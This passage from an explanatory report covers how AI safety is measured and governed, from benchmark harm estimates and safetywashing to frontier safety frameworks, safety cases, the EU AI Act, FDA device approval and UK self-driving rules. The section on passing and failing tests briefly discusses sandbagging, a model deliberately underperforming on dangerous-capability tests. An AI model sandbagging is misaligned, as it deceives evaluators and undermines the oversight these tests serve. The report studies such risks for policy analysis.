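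Yu and colleagues also consider severity in an example about teenagers who ask chatbots for mental health advice. In tests involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet they estimate that the potential harm from OpenAI's model is about 14 times as great, mainly because they put its share of this use at 59%, compared with 3% for Anthropic's.

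The two chatbots have the same failure rate, which is what should matter to a parent choosing between them. A public health official should care about the total number of failures, and would want OpenAI to fix its model first. Neither figure measures how many teenagers came to harm. The estimate relies on an assumed number of conversations per month and on a language model's grading, which exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30 items.

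### Do safety scores measure anything separate?

A safety benchmark may also measure little more than how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety. A company could do this by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and advertising its higher score on a "safety" benchmark.

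To test for the problem, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score:

capability score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + w₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to choose the weights w so that the combined score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71% for chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relationship.

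Models' scores on two tests of "alignment" with human preferences correlated closely with their capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The amount of computing power used in training predicted both alignment scores about as well as capability did.

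These two are fairly easy to criticize. People who vote for the better of two answers will often prefer the more knowledgeable one, and many researchers would not call such a vote a safety test. Ren and colleagues reply that AI companies have treated alignment with human preferences as safety research, so it is fair to check what the tests measure.

A safety improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A more capable medical model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, which would benefit its patients whatever the reason. The high correlation shows only that a higher score is poor evidence of work specifically on safety. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave models random scores would have a very low one.

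In the later NOHARM study, the safety score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with GPQA Diamond and 0.63 with LMArena. Wu and colleagues call the relationship moderate and conclude that safety needs to be measured separately. *Safetywashing* would probably describe it differently, because it treats only correlations below 40% as low. By that standard, NOHARM overlaps with general ability about as much as ability benchmarks overlap with one another.

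Both readings are defensible, because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.6 offers some reassurance that models in general are getting safer as they become more capable, but a hospital can't rely on it to choose between two leading models. Ren and colleagues' sample ran from a model with half a billion parameters to ones hundreds of times larger, and correlations across such a wide range can largely disappear among models of similar ability. The hospital would do better to test both models on cases like its own.

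### The same accuracy, different behaviour

Even a relevant benchmark may be run under conditions that users never encounter. Researchers usually send each question once, through an API (a connection for software), while most people type into a chat window with its own hidden instructions and filters. In an August 2026 audit, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues checked whether these habits matter. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through ChatGPT.

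The study used 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. It collected 4,812 responses by asking every question three times in each of four conditions, through the API or the chat window, each with web search on or off.

Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the API and the chat window. With search off, the chat window was less accurate on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it left the chat window more accurate than the API. A developer who tested through the API without search would therefore have reported somewhat higher accuracy than many users would get.

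When asked exactly the same question again, the model also gave a different answer for up to 21% of questions in some conditions. Average accuracy doesn't show how such errors are spread. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate, but one always fails on the same 10% of questions and the other has a 10% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If each model is asked every question three times, the first will fail at least once on 10% of the questions and the second on about 27%. Engineers can find the first model's weak points and warn people about them, but the second model's errors could occur on any question, so a user who has had one good answer from it has less reason to trust the next.

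Refusals can also distort accuracy. Encarnación and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy calculation and reported them separately. They found that the model often answered a question in one condition but refused it in another. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90%. It could reach 100% by refusing the eight it would have got wrong. Those refusals might be what a user needs from a medical chatbot, or they might leave someone in an emergency without advice.

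The API and the chat window also often cited different websites for the same question, even when they gave the same answer. An answer would get the same multiple-choice score whether it was based on a hospital's guidance or an anonymous forum post, but a reader who followed the link might act on very different information.

The audit covered one model, two multiple-choice benchmarks and users who were not logged in, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in other settings. It also did not measure harm. An inconsistent answer may or may not hurt someone, depending on who asked and what they did next. Researchers could learn this only by following the users, as the Swedish trial followed its patients.

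## Who decides when a frontier model is too dangerous?

Following patients for two years can show whether a screening tool helped them, but it would be unsafe to release a chatbot and wait to see whether it helps people make biological weapons. Developers of frontier models therefore try to recognise a dangerous model before they release it. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. In most cases the company that builds the model also writes the policy, picks the tests and judges the results.

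### From a feared harm to a promised safeguard

A framework connects a feared harm to a capability threshold, a test and a safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers several harms, including an attack with a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one. Anthropic's quicker tests for this threshold check how much biology the model knows. Anthropic promises safeguards including classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. It first switched on safeguards of this kind in May 2025.

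Gekker and colleagues show how to derive a threshold from the decision that depends on it. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These employees can already program and know the site, so a test of general programming would reveal little. They are more likely to lack the skill to move between computers on the network undetected. The threshold is therefore the point where the model can write code that does this and usually evades standard security software.

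A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, risk also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Aviation and nuclear regulators state their limits as probabilities of disaster or death, but AI companies rarely do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

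Neither company says what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people means 10 deaths a year on average, while a 1 in a million chance means one death every thousand years. Both risks fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so no one can tell from the definition alone which of them OpenAI would accept.

### Arguing that a model can't do it

A high score is good news for TB software, but in a test of dangerous abilities the low score is the reassuring one. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue from low scores that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They call this an inability argument, because it claims that the model couldn't do the harm even with all its safeguards removed. It runs as follows:

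1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave the meaning of "unacceptable" to somebody else, since it depends on values and on the model's benefits.
2. The developer divides cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for new kinds the developer promises to watch for them after release and to withdraw the model if necessary.
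3. For familiar kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. One is a technical person with no security training who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest combinations, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.
4. Proxy tasks take the place of the real attack. These are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.
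5. People of different skill levels attempt the same tasks, which gives the developer a pass mark. The model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
6. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model, by giving it tools, better prompts and extra training.
7. If the model still scores below the pass mark, the developer concludes that it can't provide the help described in step 3.

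Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why a step might fail. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list in step 3 may be incomplete. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile state may train the model on a private collection of software flaws, which the evaluators in step 6 could not do. If the developer has released the weights publicly, it can't withdraw the model as step 2 requires.

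The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. If the argument rests on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is about a 74% chance that all six are true. One false claim would leave the developer without a complete argument that the model is safe, though it would not mean the model is dangerous.

The reasoning in step 3 also assumes that abilities develop in a particular order. A model might be poor at guiding a beginner through a simple attack but very good at searching a million lines of code for a flaw, a skill that would interest an expert. The template measures skill rather than quantity, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. A model could stay below the pass mark if it let one fraudster attack 10,000 people at once without making any attack more sophisticated.

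### What passing and failing show

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The ability to answer biology questions may not enable a person to grow a pathogen, or a model to help someone else grow one.

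The arithmetic resembles that of TB screening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95 of them pass a sensitive test, as do 540 of the 900 harmless models. Only 5 of the 365 models that fail are dangerous, so failing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.4%. Of the 635 that pass, 95 are dangerous, so passing raises the chance only to 15%.

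Low scores are reassuring only if dangerous models nearly always pass. If testers had drawn out less of the dangerous models' capability and only 60 of the 100 had passed, 40 of the 400 models that failed would have been dangerous, which is 10%, the same rate as before the test.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score does not necessarily show that the model is unable to do a task. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered this hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging among the risks the company tracks.

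The more common difficulty now is interpreting high scores. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

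The same thing is happening with AI research, where Anthropic has a threshold for models that could take over much of its own researchers' work. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

When the evidence is ambiguous, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they intervene, and recommends designing tests that would convince them, such as a hypothetical randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed an international treaty on AI, think that developers should instead have to prove safety. With the same scores, a model in Anthropic's zone of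 ambiguity would be released under the first rule but not under the second. Anthropic has made this decision itself, and says that it has taken the cautious course in such cases by adding the safeguards.

### What twelve companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

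No company described a process for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Almost all scored zero for seeking guidance on it from the public or regulators. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning that it used relevant research and information shared within the industry. No company published a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

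The frameworks are clearer about who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although a board committee can review these decisions and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Outsiders checked roughly once a year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

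Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The low figure in the bottom row may mean that nobody yet knows how to analyse these risks well. The top row is harder to excuse, because the methods exist and most companies haven't adopted them. A company could already appoint an independent risk officer or ask outsiders how much risk they would accept.

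The scores measure companies' written promises, not their conduct. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well for a clear threshold even if the threshold was far too high. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These problems could easily change the ranking. They matter less for the finding that no company had documented how it sets its risk tolerance, because readers can check that against the frameworks.

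Developers can also change their own thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them. Google DeepMind also made its threshold for AI research less precise. An earlier version referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024, while the later one refers only to "historical rates".

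### More dangerous than what?

Several companies judge a model partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. This can be sensible, because withholding a model may protect very few people if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

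But the result depends on the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. When the baseline is the latest model on the market, risk can build up without any company taking a large step. Suppose each new release is 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. After eight releases, the risk has more than doubled, although each developer could truthfully call its contribution small.

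OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had clauses of this kind in the frameworks that SaferAI studied. Anthropic's clause let the company reduce its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release could also keep Meta's model below it. Such clauses give the least careful company a lot of influence over what the others may do.

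Fixed thresholds have a drawback too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that they could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards. A limit that applied to every developer would avoid both problems, but no company can impose one on its rivals.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version has no such unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its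 own.

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the required safeguards were beyond what any single company could do alone. For example, a company would probably need help from national security agencies to protect a model's weights from the most capable states. Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced.

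Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But a company may bind itself in advance because it expects commercial pressure to affect its judgement later. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

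The reasoning about competitors is sound for any single company, but every company can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic partly addresses this with separate commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standards. It also published its reasons, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

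Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish safety goals and report on its progress towards them. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The reviewers would see the report with few or no deletions and criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. Outsiders could learn much more this way than under the old policy, though a critical review would not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. SaferAI scored the version in force before these changes, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't reflect them.

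The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth since February. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause if it thinks it should, and in May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### Does the decision belong to the public?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. Governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI people should have to bear, so the companies have set their own tolerances. Khlaaf and Myers West think these tolerances reflect a supposed arms race with China and the companies' interest in selling AI. Their main concern is military AI, where the decision includes how many deaths are acceptable.

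They also accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", keeping the respected terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. "Safety" now refers to whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities, rather than whether a particular system is likely to hurt someone. In security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI companies use the term for people who try to get harmful answers from a model. A military official who hears that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed may assume that it has met much stricter standards than it has.

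Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case. Engineers traditionally take a limit from a separate risk analysis, then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. In Google DeepMind's framework, as Khlaaf and Myers West quote it, the developer sets a target for robustness "based on a safety case". If a developer uses one document both to choose the target and to argue that the model meets it, the model is unlikely to miss the target. Goemans and colleagues, however, keep the traditional order by taking the acceptable level of risk from outside their template, and they list ways their own argument could fail.

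Earlier American safety limits may have been set less democratically than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest when they describe broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Aviation regulators based their limit partly on an arbitrary assumption about how many ways an aircraft can fail. Few passengers had any say in the limit, but the regulators who set it were not selling the aircraft.

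Developers have a reasonable reply to some of these criticisms. The nuclear and aviation industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. Waiting for one would be unacceptable because the harm could be irreversible. Goemans and colleagues also say that nobody can yet reliably test a frontier model against a numerical limit on risk. A regulator that demanded such a test might get an impressive figure with little evidence to support it.

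Companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge. Their staff see new models first, and they know which tests have stopped working and which safeguards attackers have beaten. Thresholds also need frequent revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number attached to it. A law that named a particular biology test in 2024 would have become outdated once models routinely passed it.

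These are good reasons for involving developers, but they don't show that developers should decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but that doesn't give the engineer special insight into how much of this risk other people should bear. Companies can share what they know with outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", with protection for whistleblowers and independent testers. Public bodies can revise thresholds too. Under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office is responsible for updating the amount of computing power above which a model counts as a possible systemic risk.

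Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says in its 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It disagrees with its critics about what a company should do until third parties take on that role. Khlaaf and Myers West would not allow a model to be used in a weapon or a power station in the meantime based on the company's own assurances.

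### What the EU and California leave to developers

Two laws now require frameworks but leave much of their content to the companies. In the EU, a developer of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. It must then send the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements and explain why it decided to release each model.

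The Code also requires a safety margin to account for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people bypass. Suppose experts think that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that tests may understate its ability by 15 percentage points. The developer should then act when the measured score reaches 45%. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often have no such margin.

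But the developer still chooses how much risk to accept. It may express its estimate of the risk as a probability, or as a word such as "moderate". A developer could therefore report that a risk is moderate and that it accepts moderate risks. The AI Office could object, but the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster for judging that decision.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. Legislators defined in the law how large a harm has to be to count as catastrophic, but developers still set the capability thresholds and decide which safeguards are enough. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

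This gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may consider stopping" is much harder to break than "we will stop training if the model passes this test." Stelling and colleagues had already found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' promises to pause. A law that enforces promises works best when it also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

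The EU has stronger enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could therefore overrule a developer that considered a model's risk acceptable.

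## Whom does the law let decide how accurate is accurate enough?

EU and Californian rules for frontier models require developers to publish or submit a safety framework but let them choose how much risk to accept. The law can be more specific about how well an AI system must perform when the system has a defined job, such as screening patients or driving a car. The EU requires the company to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it. In the United States, the medical regulator can agree on the required accuracy figures with a manufacturer before a trial. The UK Parliament has set a standard for self-driving vehicles in words, and ministers must make it measurable.

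### The EU lets the company declare

The accuracy rule in the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as education and policing, and AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical scanners. High-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lives, but Article 15 specifies no numerical threshold or metric. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

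Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" here means more than the share of correct outputs. When the Commission asked for technical standards, it defined accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". A provider can therefore choose sensitivity, specificity or another metric, but it must justify the choice in its technical documentation and report accuracy for the groups of people on whom the system will be used.

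That justification matters because a provider could truthfully declare a high accuracy for the version of its software that misses more patients, as in the TB example. An authority could object that accuracy is the wrong metric for a rare disease, but only if it examined the provider's reasons.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think no single accuracy threshold could work for every high-risk system. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer, lower accuracy may be enough.

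Most providers assess their own compliance. Some products need approval from a "notified body", an organisation that governments designate to check compliance. National authorities can fine providers up to €15 million after a system reaches the market. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026, there were no adopted standards, official guidelines or court decisions on what "appropriate" means.

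### Accuracy in a product-safety law

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (2025) explains in its introduction that the AI Act regulates AI through the EU's product-safety system. The Act lists accuracy among the requirements needed to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, goes further and presents accuracy as a key way to reduce those risks.

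The Act partly addresses the safety engineers' objection that accurate components don't guarantee a safe system. Providers must also manage risks, enable human oversight and make their systems resilient to faults. Article 15 includes backups as one way to achieve that resilience. The broad definition also ties accuracy to a particular purpose.

But Article 15 doesn't require the provider to start with a tolerable amount of harm and work out the accuracy needed to stay within it, as engineers did for the pedestrian detector. A provider might choose 90% sensitivity because its main competitor advertises 88%. It may have a good risk management plan and still be unable to explain why missing one patient in ten is acceptable. An authority could ask for such an explanation, because the Commission wants accuracy assessments to take account of risks.

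### Who writes the European standards?

The EU normally leaves technical details to "harmonised standards". The Commission requests them, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may also show compliance in other ways.

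The accuracy standard is unfinished. The German standards body DIN lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, dated January 2027, in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. It also lists a separate project on accuracy alone, which began in August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy-only draft as providing terms, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard this general is unlikely to set the number of cancers or TB cases that software may miss. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft on computer vision, covers methods for measuring the quality of a system's results.

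Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, and to let providers decide which error rates are acceptable. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. But it could meet both conditions for measurement without setting a pass mark. Two laboratories might follow it exactly, both find that a product has 80% sensitivity, and still disagree about whether to approve it.

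CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official figures on how many members came from industry. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

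The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This does little to settle the complaint, because an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients, and the campaigners had asked that consultants disclose whom they represent. The Commission also defended industry's central role, saying that writing the standards takes technical knowledge and that companies are their main users.

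Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation seems mainly to monitor the work. The Commission acknowledges that long processes and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

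Seven Commission officials were registered as observers. They can't vote and don't draft the text, but the Commission can refuse to endorse the result. It has already judged an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's quality-management rule, partly because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act.

Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. After the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard, the European Parliament and member states can formally object. The committee's working documents remain confidential. A court ruling gave the public access to finished standards, but the Commission argues that it doesn't cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. That position is legally coherent, but someone who sees only the finished standard can't tell which alternatives the committee rejected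 or who opposed them.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these "significant issues" in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights. The case ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

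### What the delay changes

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Commission officials had blamed the late standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

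For now, Article 15 doesn't bind providers. Some may avoid it for longer, because a company that sold one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the requirements. The full requirements apply once it significantly changes the design. A company that sells hiring software to private employers, for example, could launch it just before the deadline and then hesitate to make a major improvement, because it would have to justify the new version's accuracy.

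The new regulation also changes which law applies to some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements, possibly including those on accuracy, because other product laws give equal or better protection. AI in machinery moves to the machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to match the AI Act's protection. People who regulate particular products could therefore decide part of what is "appropriate", and they may be better placed to set a figure than a committee writing for every sector.

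### The FDA and the eye-disease test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates medical AI product by product. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. It was the first device to give a screening result without a doctor also having to interpret the images.

The task was narrow. The patients were adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff at an ordinary clinic photographed both eyes with a specified camera, and the software reported whether the patient had "more than mild" disease. A positive result meant the patient should see an eye specialist, and a negative result meant repeating the test in 12 months. A patient with mild retinopathy therefore counted as a negative, and so did one with an eye disease the software was not designed to find.

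The manufacturer, IDx, enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Its goals, fixed before the trial, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the labels, using wider and more detailed images than the software received. The FDA reported these results for the 819 people who had both a label and a reading from the software:

| Measure | Goal | Result | People |
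|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.4% | 173 of 198 with more than mild disease |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% | 556 of 621 without it |

The software missed 25 people and raised 65 false alarms. In 2018, Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, and colleagues published slightly different figures, adjusted for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. They reported that the software's sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the goal.

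The table also leaves out 33 people whose photographs were too poor for the software to read. A clinic could send such patients to a specialist, which would protect them but add to the specialist's workload. Neither sensitivity nor specificity reflects that extra work, so the trial's results also include the share of patients whose images the software could read, which was 96.1%.

IDx ran and paid for the trial after discussing its design with the FDA. Manufacturers usually propose the accuracy targets, and the FDA can comment on them before a trial begins. This gives the regulator a chance to reject a weak target while the company can still change the study. Setting the target in advance also prevents the company from deciding that 80% sensitivity is enough only after seeing that result. But the discussion is largely private, and nothing obliged IDx or the FDA to ask people with diabetes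 how many missed cases they would accept.

The FDA created a new category of device, whose makers must submit evidence of clinical performance. A later manufacturer can seek clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 85% figure that one company and the FDA accepted for one trial can therefore influence what the next company has to show, although the FDA did not make it a legal minimum for later products.

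In its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA doesn't set a general pass mark either. It asks manufacturers to test on data independent of the training data, report uncertainty, and show results for relevant patient groups. If a doctor will use the output, the FDA may also ask for evidence of how well the doctor and the device perform together. Their joint performance can matter more than the model's own score, as the British chatbot trial shows.

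Under guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer can also ask the agency to approve planned changes in advance, along with the tests and acceptance criteria that each new version must meet. For example, an approved plan might let a company release a retrained model without a new application if the model's sensitivity stays above an agreed figure. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images, such as IDx-DR, still counts.

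### Britain's careful and competent driver

To be authorised under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without human control. The Act sets no crash rate or other numerical threshold for this, but requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging it. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

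British courts already use a similar phrase. Driving is careless if it falls below what a competent and careful driver would do, and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts apply that test to one person's conduct after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance about a vehicle that may drive millions of miles.

The Law Commissions, which reviewed the subject for the government, considered other standards, including being safer than the average human driver. The average driver could be much less safe than a careful one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people drive 1,000 million miles and have 1,000 crashes that cause injuries, and that drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for 400 of the crashes but only 100 million of the miles. The average rate is then 1 crash per million miles, but the remaining, careful drivers have 600 crashes in 900 million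 miles, or about 0.67 per million. A self-driving vehicle with 0.8 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

If the vehicle replaced average drivers, it would still make the roads safer and could meet the Act's second aim while failing the first. If it mainly replaced careful drivers, it would fail both. Ministers would need to know who stops driving, which they can't learn from any test of the vehicle.

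Regulators can also make the standard measurable by describing how a careful driver would react. UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems do this for cases such as a car cutting in front. Their model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If a regulator assumed a reaction time of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, the distance would fall to 15 metres, and the vehicle would have to avoid some crashes that now count as unavoidable.

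In June 2025 the Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the safety principles, including how to interpret the standard and measure whether vehicles meet it. Anyone could respond. The Act also requires the transport secretary to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and to put the statement before Parliament, where either House can block it.

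### The objection to human baselines

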